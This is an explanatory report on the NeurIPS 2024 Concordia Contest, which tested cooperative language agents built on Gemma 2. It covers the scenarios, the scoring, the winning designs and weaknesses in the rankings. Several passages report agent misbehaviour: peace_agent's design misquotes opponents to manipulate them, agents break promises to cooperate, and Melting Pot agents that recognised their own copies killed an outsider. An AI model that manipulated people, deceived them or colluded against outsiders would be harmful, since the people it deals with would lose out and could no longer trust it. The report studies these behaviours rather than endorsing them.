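# The NeurIPS 2024 Concordia Contest on Cooperative Language Agents and Its Results

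## What the contest was and who took part

The Concordia Contest was a competition at NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest annual machine learning conferences. Its organisers wanted to find out whether a language agent could cooperate with strangers in a situation its designer had never seen. A language agent is a program that describes its situation to a large language model, asks what to say or do next, and treats the reply as its action. Each team wrote its own agent, but every agent had to use the same model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. That model was small even in 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what language agents can do today.

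The situations in the contest were mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose someone selling a used bicycle would accept anything above £60 and the buyer would pay anything up to £100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but every pound off the price is a gain for the buyer and a loss for the seller, and if both hold out for too long there's no sale. Fishing grounds that everyone is tempted to overfish have the same structure, and so do public goods that everyone would like somebody else to pay for. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) argue in the organisers' paper on the results, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, that existing benchmarks mostly leave out such situations, as researchers tend to test agents either in outright competition or with a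 fixed partner.

The "strangers" part of the question is about zero-shot generalization, which means doing well on a kind of case without any practice on it. Machine-learning researchers normally test for this on data they have held back. The contest's organisers held back social situations instead. Designers wrote their agents without knowing where the test would take place, how the other characters would behave, or even what memories and personality their own character would have. The organisers called this a "veil of ignorance", a phrase they borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls.

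The hidden tests came from the same five families of situation that teams had practised on, but with a different time, place, number of players and set of co-players. For example, teams could expect their agents to haggle with another merchant, but could not know how stubborn that merchant would be.

### How a Concordia simulation runs

The contest is named after Concordia, Google DeepMind's open-source library for simulating language agents that interact through text. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, presented it mainly as a tool for social science, with examples such as a small-town election and a quarrel over damaged property. They took the basic design from tabletop games like Dungeons & Dragons, where players say what they are trying to do and a Game Master tells them what happens.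 In Concordia, the Game Master is part of the software and, like the agents, relies on a language model.

Take the bicycle again, with one agent playing the seller, Alice, and another playing the buyer, Bob. A single exchange goes roughly like this:

1. Alice's agent receives an observation, which is just a sentence or two in English: Bob has looked over the bicycle and offered £70. The observation goes straight into the agent's long-term memory, a growing store of such sentences.
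2. That store soon becomes too long for the language model to read in one go. So the agent has components, pieces of code that each look after one aspect of Alice's situation, such as her plan or her finances. A component searches the memory, usually asks the language model for a summary, and ends up with a short statement ("Alice needs the money by Friday"). Some components can be ordinary code that only does sums.
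3. The agent joins these statements into a prompt and asks the language model what Alice does next. The answer is an intended action: Alice offers to let the bicycle go for £80.
4. The Game Master takes this attempt, decides what comes of it, and writes an event statement. It also tracks quantities that the experimenter wants kept straight, such as how much money everyone has. If Bob tries to pay with cash he doesn't own, the Game Master tells him that the action was invalid.
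5. The Game Master sends new observations to the characters who would have noticed the event. Somebody in another room hears nothing. Then the cycle starts again.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also put this in mathematical form. Without the time indices, and with slightly simpler letters, the two central steps are:

action ~ p( · | f(z) )

event ~ p( · | g(w), action )

Here p is the language model, z stands for the statements of the agent's components, and w for those of the Game Master's components. The functions f and g turn these statements into prompts. The sign ~ means that the text on the left is drawn at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns given the prompt on the right, so two runs of the same scene with the same agents can differ. Contestants wrote the scaffold, the code around the model that prepares its prompts, keeps memory and does calculations, but they could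 not change p.

The default agent design draws on the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who argued that people mostly act by asking what sort of situation they are in, what sort of person they are, and what such a person would do there. Vezhnevets and colleagues bet that a language model trained on huge amounts of human writing could answer those questions reasonably well, given enough of a character's history. The organisers gave contestants a starter notebook named after the three questions.

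The contest ran on version 1.8.9 of the Concordia library, which Google DeepMind has since reworked. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 version, in which players and Game Masters are the same kind of object and users build either one from interchangeable components.

### The Melting Pot contest and the move to language

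Many of the same people ran the contest's predecessor, the Melting Pot contest, at NeurIPS 2023. It was about cooperation between reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. The agents acted in four game-like worlds made of small coloured tiles, and each saw only a window of pixels around itself. In one world, Clean Up, the group does best if every agent divides its time between cleaning, which helps the others, and collecting rewards.

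*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 600 participants. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, where the organisers ran their agents through 51 held-out test scenarios that the teams could not see beforehand. Eight of the 23 scored above the best baseline.

The results are less encouraging for cooperation than they first appear. The top-ranked entry was a set of hand-written rules, one for each world, that included a way to tell the team's own agents from outsiders. Many teams scored highly while the other characters did badly. In one recorded game, two copies of a submitted agent killed the only outsider and then peacefully shared the territory. The ranking counted only what the submitted agents earned, so it did not discourage this. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used more varied scenarios and more than one measure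 of social welfare, and said these lessons would inform a successor contest built on Concordia.

The Concordia Contest kept the basic structure of its predecessor. In both contests, the organisers defined each situation separately from the characters in it, so that they could place the same agent in different groups. They tested each agent both in groups made up mostly of its own copies and in groups where other agents were the majority. Teams practised on public scenarios before the organisers scored them on hidden ones.

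Language also changed what teams submitted and what the organisers could test. In Melting Pot, each team trained a separate group of agents for each of the four worlds, and only the other players were new in the final test. In the Concordia Contest, each team submitted one agent for all settings, and the final test changed both the setting and the other players. The winning Melting Pot entry navigated with a standard path-search algorithm, which would be little help in arguing about wages. Because Concordia agents could say anything, the organisers could test skills that are hard to express by moving around a grid. *The Concordia Contest*, the abstract on the NeurIPS site, lists promise-keeping, reputation, compromise and sanctioning among these skills.

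In a tile world, fixed rules settle what happens when two agents collide, but in Concordia a language model often determines the outcome, which adds another source of error to the result. It is also less clear what counts as an unseen situation. A reinforcement-learning agent that starts from nothing has no prior exposure to social dilemmas, whereas a language model has been trained on text about thousands of them. Vezhnevets and colleagues had already warned that asking a model to play the Prisoner's Dilemma (the textbook game in which each side gains by betraying the other, though both would do better by cooperating) is not a valid experiment, because the model's training data includes countless papers on it. The usual remedy is to hide the same incentives inside a different story. This helps, but it still seems fairer to call the contest's hidden scenarios new to the agents' designers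 than new to the model.

### Organisers, aims and money

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, ran the contest with colleagues from Google DeepMind, MIT, UC Berkeley and University College London. The foundation and Google DeepMind paid for it. Chandler Smith of the foundation is listed first among the fourteen organisers. Six of the organisers, all at Google DeepMind, had also co-written the original paper on Concordia, the test bed, so the people who built it were heavily involved in designing the contest.

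The contest's stated aims changed slightly over time. Before the event, the organisers wrote on the official contest page, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, that they mainly wanted to advance the "cooperative intelligence" of language agents. They defined this as an agent's ability to reach its own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners. They also hoped to build agreement on how to measure cooperation. In the foundation's short March 2025 report, *Concordia Contest*, Smith wrote that the main aim had been to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models. The secondary aims were to get better agents and to learn from them which designs cooperate more.

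Recruitment began with a hackathon on 6–8 September 2024, which the foundation ran with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), mentions a $2,000 prize pool for the weekend and a chance to get used to the software. The contest itself offered $10,000 in prizes, $10,000 in travel grants and an invitation for the top performers to co-author the results paper.

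The organisers also offered $50,000 in computing credits to people from under-resourced and underrepresented groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation later reported that contestants received $33,000 in computing support. It did not explain the difference, but applications closed on 5 October, early in the contest, which may have contributed. Smith and colleagues report that 14 of the 20 teams that answered a survey afterwards felt held back by a lack of computing resources.

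### Dates

Sources give different dates for the development phase, in which teams could submit an agent once a day and get a score back. The foundation announced that it would run from 18 September to 31 October 2024. In late September, Baarslag (2024), one of the contest's advisers, repeated the 31 October deadline in *Call for participation*, a mailing-list message. But Smith and colleagues date the phase from 15 September to 15 November, with final submissions due on 19 November. The most likely explanation for the later end is a two-week extension, although they don't mention one. If their dates are right, teams had about two months to work on their agents instead of the advertised six weeks.

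The winners learned their places at the conference, in Smith's *Winner Announcement* on Sunday 15 December. The full analysis appeared a year later. NeurIPS required organisers of 2024 competitions to write a paper on the results and submit it to the 2025 Datasets and Benchmarks track. Reviewers would be given the original proposal, and organisers had to justify any departure from it.

### Participants and winners

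The contest drew 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The Melting Pot contest the year before had more than three times as many participants but slightly fewer final teams, at 23. The participants Smith and colleagues credit by name include researchers at Peking University, King's College London and the University of Toronto, three people from the Colombian bank Bancolombia, and many who worked independently.

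The Cooperative AI Foundation named three winners and two honourable mentions:

| Place | Agent | Team | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | taehun_cgcal | Taehun Cha | Korea University (PhD candidate) |
| Second | fluffyagent_v16 | Avinaash Anand Kulandaivel | Independent |
| Third | hgyun_loss_aversion_agent_v3_plus2 | Hyeonggeun Yun | Companoid Labs and Herbert Computer |
| Honourable mention | super_agent | Sneheel Sarangi, Chetan Talele | Independent |
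| Honourable mention | In2AI Megamind | Aleksey Korshuk, Alexander Buyantuev, Ilya Makarov | Coframe |

All three winners were teams of one.

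## How the contest tested cooperation

### Definitions of cooperative intelligence

The organisers based their idea of cooperative intelligence on a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention other people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared experts' definitions of human intelligence and summarised them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, each time the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The definition doesn't specify how the agent does this, so it can cover a person, a rat or a computer program.

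The Cooperative AI Foundation's definition adds other agents and requires an agent to promote social welfare while pursuing its own goals. Trivedi and colleagues had used nearly the same wording for the Melting Pot contest, crediting Legg and Hutter. For simplicity, they treated social welfare as the sum of all agents' returns.

In the results paper, Smith and colleagues define a cooperatively intelligent agent more narrowly, as one that finds and secures mutual gains across many environments and partners. For example, a deal that earns one player £10 and costs another £3 raises total welfare by £7, so it could pass the foundation's test. But it isn't a mutual gain, because the second player would have been better off without it. The narrower definition has a practical advantage because nobody has to decide whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss.

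It also fails to account for cases where two players gain at the expense of a third. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues warn that groups can use cooperative skills to exclude outsiders. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that the ability to commit to a fair agreement can also be used to make threats, and concedes that cooperative intelligence still needs a full definition.

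### The protocol

The protocol starts with a substrate, E, which is a situation without its players:

E = ⟨S, O, A, T⟩

S is the set of states the world could be in, such as who holds the apples and who holds the coins. O covers what each player might observe, and A covers what each might do. Once all the players have acted, T gives the probability of each possible next state and of what the players then observe. Scoring is added later, once the substrate has players, so the list doesn't include the rewards a game theorist would normally expect.

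A strategy is a rule that takes everything a player has seen and done so far and assigns probabilities to its next action. The submitted agent, or focal agent, follows the strategy π, and the background agents follow ρ. Adding a mode, m, completes the scenario:

G = ⟨E, ρ, m⟩

The score s(G, π) is a single number for how well strategy π does in scenario G. For example, E might be a fruit market, ρ might be "concede very slowly", and m might specify one focal agent among several traders who bargain this way.

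The mode determines who is in the majority. In resident mode, most of the players are copies of the focal agent and a few follow ρ. If those few are cooperative, the scenario tests whether cooperation stays stable when they join. If they aren't, it tests whether the copies can resist them. In visitor mode, the focal agent is in the minority and has to learn the majority's conventions and adapt to them, because even an excellent scheme for taking turns is useless if nobody else follows it.

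Smith and colleagues borrowed this pairing from evolutionary game theory, which studies whether a common strategy can survive when a few individuals start doing something else. Trivedi and colleagues give a more practical reason for testing both. One individual who takes too much from a shared resource may do no harm, but a whole group doing so can destroy it.

The organisers also wanted the scenarios to be "cooperation-eliciting", meaning that the focal agent can reach its own goal only by finding and achieving mutual gains. Otherwise an agent might score highly just by being good at taking things from people. To design such scenarios, they sorted the possible strategies in each substrate into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, much as the economist Thomas Schelling reduced messy group problems to a choice between two options. They then wrote background agents that follow familiar human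 patterns, including naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation (cooperating as long as others do).

### The five substrates

**Reality Show.** Contestants play a series of small games, and before each one they get a chance to talk. The games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Dafoe and colleagues give simple payoffs for all three, which are textbook illustrations rather than the contest's own numbers:

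| Your payoff when... | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players need an added reason to cooperate, such as the prospect of meeting again. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Talking is of limited help because both have a reason to say they're going straight. In Stag Hunt, a player gains nothing by betraying a partner who cooperates, but each hunter may go after a hare alone for fear that the other will. A simple promise can solve this problem. An agent therefore has to work out which game it's in before it can tell how much a promise will help.

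In **Pub Coordination**, a group of friends each choose a pub for the evening. Each friend wants the others to come to their favourite pub but would rather give way than drink alone, so the conflict is mild. Pubs sometimes close unexpectedly, and not all of the friends know.

In **Haggling**, two to four merchants in Fruitville negotiate prices over several rounds. Their conflict is over the price, as in the bicycle sale.

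In **Labor Collective Action**, workers decide each day whether to strike or keep working. If enough of them strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise wages for everyone, including those who never joined. Strikers lose their pay in the meantime, so each worker would do best if only the others went on strike. The characters include a labour organiser. The dispute lasts several days, so workers can react to what their colleagues did earlier.

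In the State Formation scenario, two villages threatened by raiders need an alliance. Their elders have to agree on what each village will contribute to the common defence, and each village would like the other to contribute more. The elders also answer to influential people at home, and a treaty both elders like may still fail if their villagers won't support it.

### Scoring one sale

Smith and colleagues quote from a haggling episode in which one of the submitted agents plays a fruit seller, Maeve Parsnipvale. The buyer, Linnea, is unimpressed by some bruised apples. Maeve says they would still make a delicious pie and offers them at one and a half coins each, adding that she paid two. She would lose money at that price, unless she is bluffing about what she paid. Linnea offers one coin, Maeve suggests one and a quarter, and they eventually agree.

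The quoted passages don't include the payoffs, so this simpler example of a sale uses invented numbers. An apple costs the seller 1 coin, the buyer can resell it for 4, and the price can be anything from 0 to 4.

1. The focal agent, playing the seller, observes that the buyer has offered 1.5 coins.
2. Its scaffold looks up the cost of the apple and the earlier offers, and puts them in a prompt. The language model replies that the seller asks for 2 coins.
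3. The buyer accepts, and the Game Master records a sale at 2 coins.
4. The seller's raw score is the price minus the cost, which is 2 − 1 = 1.
5. The worst possible result would be to give the apple away, for a raw score of −1. The best would be to sell at 4 coins, for a raw score of 3.

The organisers put every raw score on a scale from 0 to 1 with the same formula:

normalised score = (raw − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

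In this case it gives (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.5. The minimum and maximum are the theoretical limits for the scenario, rather than the worst and best results that any agent got. If a raw score was minus infinity, the organisers replaced it with the minimum.

Normalising puts all scenarios on the same scale, but a given score can mean different things in different scenarios. If the seller above had walked away without a deal, the raw score would have been 0 and the normalised score 0.25, even though nobody cooperated. If the seller had held out for 3 coins, the normalised score would have been 0.75 instead of 0.5. The two merchants together gain 3 coins at either price, so the seller would have scored higher only by leaving the buyer with less.

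### Controls and the single-model rule

The final test used 14 held-out scenarios. The agents' designers knew the scoring protocol but not the scenarios' settings or characters, a condition called the "veil of ignorance". The organisers wanted agents to work out through interaction what cooperation meant in each new situation.

The rules also limited how many times an agent could call the language model at each step, and how much text it could send and receive. This kept all the agents in the same "weight category" and made the cost of the evaluation predictable. Agents couldn't use plug-ins or outside databases during the test, and teams had to share their code privately with the organisers for checking.

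The strictest control was the shared model, Gemma 2. Smith and colleagues write a focal agent's strategy as

π = LLM(f(o))

where o is what the agent observes, f is the team's scaffold, and LLM is the shared model. The formula is a little too neat, since an agent could call the model several times before acting, but it shows what the rule achieved. When one submission beat another, a better model couldn't be the reason.

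The organisers wanted to stop teams with more money from buying an advantage and to make the contest affordable for more people. They had compared Gemma 2 with other models, including Llama and Mistral, and judged that it offered the best performance for its cost. The evaluation model was less consistent during development than in the final test, and some participants complained that a change to it midway through the contest had disrupted their baselines.

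Because of the rule, the contest measured how well scaffolds work with one small model, Gemma 2. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that language models sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, and a sensible negotiating plan is of little use if the model can't carry it out. A scaffold that makes up for Gemma 2's weaknesses might also fail to help a stronger model, or even make it perform worse.

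There is some evidence that the choice of model matters particularly for cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. The models behaved similarly when they had to compete or coordinate, but differed over cooperation. The same contest submissions might therefore have ranked differently with another model.

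### Whether the score measures cooperation

Smith and colleagues describe the score in two ways that don't obviously match. In the protocol, they base it on the proportion of players who adopt jointly cooperative strategies. In the appendix, they write that a reward model based on a language model scored agents according to the outcomes the Game Master produced, and that the cooperation scores were based on individual returns. The Cooperative AI Foundation had also announced before the contest that it would rank submissions by average returns.

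The second description is probably closer to what the organisers did. A proportion already lies between 0 and 1, so there would be little reason to rescale it using a theoretical minimum and maximum, and it can't be minus infinity. The proportion of cooperators looks more like the ideal that the returns were meant to track.

How well they track it depends on the scenario. Resident mode should do fairly well. In the Melting Pot contest, Trivedi and colleagues averaged returns over all the focal agents in a group. If the Concordia organisers did the same, two copies haggling with each other couldn't raise their score by arguing about the price. In the invented apple sale, the seller gains the price minus 1 and the buyer gains 4 minus the price, so their average gain is 1.5 coins whatever they agree. It falls to zero if they don't agree at all, which leaves making the deal as the only thing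 that counts. (The copies could still do well by mistreating an outsider, as happened in Melting Pot.)

In visitor mode, an agent can more easily earn high returns without cooperating. A lone seller earns more by pushing up the price, as long as the buyer doesn't walk away. If three strikers out of five workers are enough to win a pay rise, and the other four strike, a focal agent that keeps working collects its wages today and the same rise as everyone else later. The strikers may punish it for this if the dispute goes on, and then it would have earned more by cooperating. But naive altruists, one of the types the organisers used as a model for background agents, wouldn't punish it.

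Normalisation doesn't remove this problem. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in the table range from −0.5 to 1.5. In a single round, a player would get a normalised score of 0.75 for cooperating with a cooperative partner and 1 for betraying them.

Some of the test scenarios included deliberately uncooperative partners. Against someone who always defects, cooperating in the same game earns −0.5 and defecting earns 0. An agent that keeps cooperating therefore improves one version of the score, the proportion of cooperators, but worsens the other, its own return. Returns seem the better measure here, because an agent that lets itself be cheated indefinitely isn't showing much cooperative intelligence. The organisers included these partners to see whether agents could adapt when there was no opportunity to cooperate, so a high score in such a scenario is evidence of good self-defence but not of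 mutual gains.

Smith and colleagues are also inconsistent about the conditions for cooperation. They write that they guaranteed these conditions in both the development and evaluation phases, but soon afterwards they write that only most of the scenarios were meant to meet them and that some evaluation scenarios had uncooperative populations. The background agents in the development phase were all cooperation-oriented, so teams had less chance to practise for uncooperative ones, although the organisers gave them a hint by telling them to avoid "irrational losses". In the survey after the contest, participants reported that the evaluation metrics sometimes didn't fit their intuitive idea of cooperation.

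An accurate count of cooperative acts would not show why an agent cooperated. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a later Cooperative AI Foundation article on how to evaluate agents, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that it's hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability in complicated scenarios. An agent that is bad at pursuing its goals may also look cooperative because it fails to notice a chance to exploit someone. The foundation separately distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. The contest is better evidence of what agents can do, since their designers knew the scoring rule and were competing for prizes.

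The published rankings use only the focal agents' scores, so they don't show whether an agent did well with its partners or at their expense. The Game Master also scored the other players, so the organisers could have checked how far returns and cooperation diverged by comparing each focal agent's return with its partners' returns.

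## What the teams built and how the agents ranked

Every team had to use Gemma 2, so the agents differed only in their scaffolds. Smith and colleagues include the teams' own descriptions of 19 agents in the results paper. Most are a sentence or two long and explain the idea behind an agent but not the prompts used to implement it.

### How the agents decided what to do

The winner, Taehun Cha's taehun_cgcal, looks for common ground with the other characters while tracking its own expected profit. Cha's laboratory says in *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024* that the agent considers both before it acts. In the bicycle sale, Alice and Bob might both want to finish today, which is a reason to settle quickly. Tracking expected profit would stop Alice from settling at £55 when the bicycle is worth £60 to her. Neither description explains what the agent does when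 the two conflict, which is probably the hardest part of the design.

The runner-up, fluffyagent_v16, first turns a few observations into a structured model of the situation and the people in it. It then uses a prompt based on game theory and bounded rationality (the idea that people decide with limited time and information) to have the language model reason about the situation as a trusted adviser would. Finally, a custom component combines all of this and chooses an action.

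Hyeonggeun Yun's agent, which came third, draws on research on loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than we enjoy an equal gain. It gives each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picks the one with the smallest expected loss. Applied strictly, this rule would sometimes prevent cooperation. In a Stag Hunt, only hunting the stag can leave a player worse off than before, so an agent that minimised losses would always choose the hare. Yun's agent did well anyway, perhaps because it also counted a missed opportunity as a loss.

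The agent called super_agent combines theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want) with a fixed aversion to risk. It considers each character's personality and state of mind before deciding what to say or do. Its designers adapted the risk-averse strategy to each kind of scenario.

Megamind's team thought no single strategy would suit every interaction. Their agent looks at what has happened so far, picks the "expert" personality that seems best able to counter its opponents, and acts for both immediate reward and long-term performance. The team called this a mixture of experts, a term that usually refers to a neural network with specialised parts. Every expert had to run on the same Gemma 2 model, so the experts were presumably different sets of instructions.

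Agents further down the rankings used similar ideas, so these descriptions don't alone explain why some agents did better. An agent built around theory of mind, synthetic_tom, came tenth in the first round. J7_se7en, which worked through a long series of questions about emotions, social standing and risk, came last. One team combined the hostage negotiator Chris Voss's bargaining techniques with the economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, and finished 14th. An agent that followed a simple rule, choosing whatever reduced risk while still serving its current goals, came sixth.

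Two teams built agents that tried to recognise copies of themselves, as the winner of the Melting Pot contest had done. Secret AIgent used this to cooperate with its copies, and Sherlock switched strategy depending on whether it had found likely allies. They came 20th and 23rd in the first round, both below the organisers' baseline.

The designers of peace_agent described an adversarial strategy in which the agent repeated what opponents had said they would do, but selectively and with changes, to manipulate their reasoning. This could work because a language agent's prompt often includes the recent conversation. If Bob keeps referring to "the £65 we discussed" when Alice had said £80, the false figure may influence Alice's next decision. The designers also described the contest as zero-sum, meaning that one side can gain only what the other loses, although the organisers had built the scenarios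 around mutual gains. No agent called peace_agent appears in the published rankings, so it's unclear how well the strategy worked.

The organisers compared all of these with their own baseline, the rational agent. Smith and colleagues don't explain how it makes decisions, and its name isn't a reliable guide to how it does. Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that Concordia agents generally have no explicit utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a numerical value, and don't choose actions by simulating several futures and comparing them. A language model prompted to imitate an economist is still predicting words, even if it looks rational. One submission included an explicit utility function, written in Python, and came eighth in the first round.

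### The first round

In the first round, the organisers tested the 25 submissions and the rational agent with background agents they had written themselves. Megamind came first with an Elo rating of 1588, and the last of the five submissions to advance had 1562. Fifteen submissions finished above the rational agent, which had 1477. The Cooperative AI Foundation likewise reported that 15 submissions had beaten its highest baseline, although only five were clearly better in a regression in the results paper.

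Elo ratings come from chess. They use only wins, losses and draws, which is convenient when a score of 0.6 may be excellent in one scenario and poor in another. In the first round, the submissions didn't meet each other, so a win presumably meant scoring higher than another agent in the same scenario. Under the standard formula, the probability that agent i beats agent j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ) / 400))

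where rᵢ and rⱼ are their ratings. For Megamind and the fifth-placed agent, the difference is 1562 − 1588 = −26. Since 10^(−26/400) is about 0.861, the probability is 1/1.861, or about 54%. Megamind would therefore be expected to lose 46 of every 100 comparisons with the agent in fifth place. Against the rational agent, 111 points below it, the formula gives Megamind about a 65% chance.

After each result, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls:

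new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. K sets how quickly ratings change, and 32 is a common choice in chess. With K at 32, Megamind would gain about 15 points for beating the fifth-placed agent and lose about 17 for losing to it, so a couple of results could change the order of the leaders.

The cut-off for the final was even closer. larg_best_option_agent missed the final in sixth place with 1558 points, four fewer than the loss-aversion agent, which went on to win third prize. A four-point gap gives the higher-rated agent only a 50.6% chance of beating the other.

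### Cross-play

The leading agents then played each other. Smith and colleagues call them the "final six" and at one point write that the top six agents advanced, but their own tables show five submissions and the rational agent. These are the Elo ratings:

| Agent | First round | Cross-play | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 | 1546 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 | 1538 | 1526 |
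| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 | 1524 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 | 1486 |
| Rational agent | 1477 | 1459 | 1443 |
| Megamind | 1588 | 1433 | 1475 |

Cha's agent rose from fourth to first, although its rating fell by three points. This is possible because an Elo rating is relative to the group in which it is calculated. The ratings average 1500 in both rounds, but the first-round average included many weak agents. The six agents in cross-play had averaged about 1556 in the first round, so if the gaps between their ratings had stayed the same, each would have lost about 56 points.

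Megamind lost 155 points, far more than this adjustment explains, and fell from first place to last, 26 points below the rational agent. The rational agent lost only 18 points, so its standing relative to the other five improved in cross-play.

An agent that does well with one set of partners can easily do badly with another. Suppose two merchants can share a gain of 3 coins. A tough agent insists on 2 of them, while a flexible one asks for 1.5 but will accept 1. With easy-going partners, the tough agent earns 2 coins per deal and the flexible one earns 1.5. With partners who all insist on 2 coins, the tough agent never makes a deal and earns nothing, while the flexible one still earns 1, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed its behaviour.

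Megamind's team designed it to pick a personality that would counter its opponents, and personalities that worked against the organisers' characters may have failed against other teams' agents. Cha's agent looked for common ground, which may have worked better when its partners were capable negotiators. Luck is another possible explanation, because when several agents are about equally good, the one that comes first has probably been lucky and may not be lucky again.

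No experiment separated these explanations, so the reasons for the final's outcome are less certain than the outcome itself. The organisers could have tested them by running the finalists in the same scenarios with both sets of partners, or by replacing Megamind's choice of personalities with a single fixed one to see whether the fall disappeared.

The combined ratings include the cross-play results, so they can't independently confirm those results, though Smith and colleagues treat the ratings as confirmation of the final order.

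### Other ways to rank the same results

Elo has some well-known weaknesses. It gives each agent a single number, so it can't represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, where it would rate all three players equally and predict that every game is a toss-up. An agent's rating also depends on which other agents take part. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If there are ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time, even though the copies don't change how A and C play against each other.

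Lanctot and colleagues propose ranking agents with the methods used for elections. Each task acts as a voter and ranks the agents from best to worst, so the scores on different tasks don't have to be comparable. The contest organisers tried three voting rules and an experimental variant:

- Copeland's method counts how many other agents each agent beats in a majority of votes, with half a point for a tie.
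- Ranked Pairs accepts the most decisive of these pairwise victories first and ignores any later one that would create a cycle.
- Iterative Maximal Lotteries finds the agent, or random mixture of agents, that no other mixture beats on average, puts the agents in it at the top, removes them and repeats the process with the rest.
- Evaluation without Aggregation applies the lottery method to individual runs instead of averaging repeated runs first.

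In cross-play, Elo and all three voting rules ranked Cha's agent first, fluffyagent_v16 second and the loss-aversion agent third. The voting rules all ranked Megamind fourth and the rational agent last, so the claim that Megamind fell below the baseline is true only for Elo.

Megamind's two Copeland points mean that it beat both super_agent and the rational agent in a majority of votes. It could still have a lower Elo rating than either of them if those wins were narrow and its losses to the top three were heavy, because Copeland's method ignores the margin of victory.

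The first round is much less clear. An equals sign marks a tie:

| Agent | Elo | Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Without Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= |
| Rational agent | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= |

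Cha's agent ranges from second to 13th. Smith and colleagues mistakenly write that it was never among the top five submissions in this round, though they rank it fourth under Elo in the same sentence. It was also fourth under the lottery method and joint second under Copeland's. But if the organisers had chosen their five finalists from either of the last two columns, the eventual winner wouldn't have reached the final. Under the lottery method, the loss-aversion agent would have missed the final instead.

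The lottery scores also contain a cycle among the three agents ranked behind Megamind, which are super_agent (17.43), xaurish_v2v_agent (17.31) and taehun_cgcal (17.25). Agents on the same level have the same whole number in their scores, and the decimals are their shares of the winning mixture. These three decimals add up to 1, apart from rounding, so the agents form one group. Each beats one of the others and loses to the other, so their order from second to fourth means little here.

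Under Evaluation without Aggregation, fluffyagent_v16 scored 9.33 and has the largest share in a top group of five agents, though Smith and colleagues call it the sole winner.

The Ranked Pairs column also has a problem. Megamind's Copeland score is 25, so it beat each of the 25 other agents head to head. Ranked Pairs always picks such an agent as the winner, as Lanctot and colleagues explain, but the published table has Megamind tied with super_agent. The table's Ranked Pairs scores add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents, as Copeland scores must. The organisers may have accidentally printed a second Copeland count, based on different data, under the wrong name. Until someone recalculates the figures, eighth place for Cha's agent is weak evidence of how it does under Ranked Pairs.

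### What the contestants reported

Twenty teams answered the organisers' survey after the contest. All had studied logs or replays of their agents, and 18 had run small experiments or simulations. Fourteen teams were short of computing power, and they said the shortage had restricted how much they could test and how many models they could try.

The evaluation model changed midway through the contest, and the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that Concordia's code was also still changing. Teams reported bugs in the tutorials, incomplete logs and difficulty reproducing the online evaluation on their own computers. A change in an agent's score could therefore have had little to do with what its designers had just changed.

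Nearly everyone watched the public leaderboard, which was so unstable that several teams aimed for consistent results instead of an occasional high score. Many tried to guess rivals' tactics from their agents' names, and a few teams disguised their own agents' names to make this harder.

The most difficult problem was the language model itself. Contestants often found that their agents didn't do what they had said they would. In the Reality Show scenarios, for example, an agent might promise to cooperate and then betray its partner without having planned to deceive it. Teams also struggled to get their agents to infer what others intended, and tried prompts that made the model reason step by step or compare several answers to the same question.

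Smith and colleagues correlated the survey answers with final rank. Self-rated skill in open-source codebases had the strongest correlation, at −0.95. First place is rank 1, so a negative correlation means teams with higher ratings tended to finish higher. The correlation was −0.81 for programming in general and only −0.10 for machine learning. For experience with language models it was +0.48, so teams that reported more experience tended to do worse.

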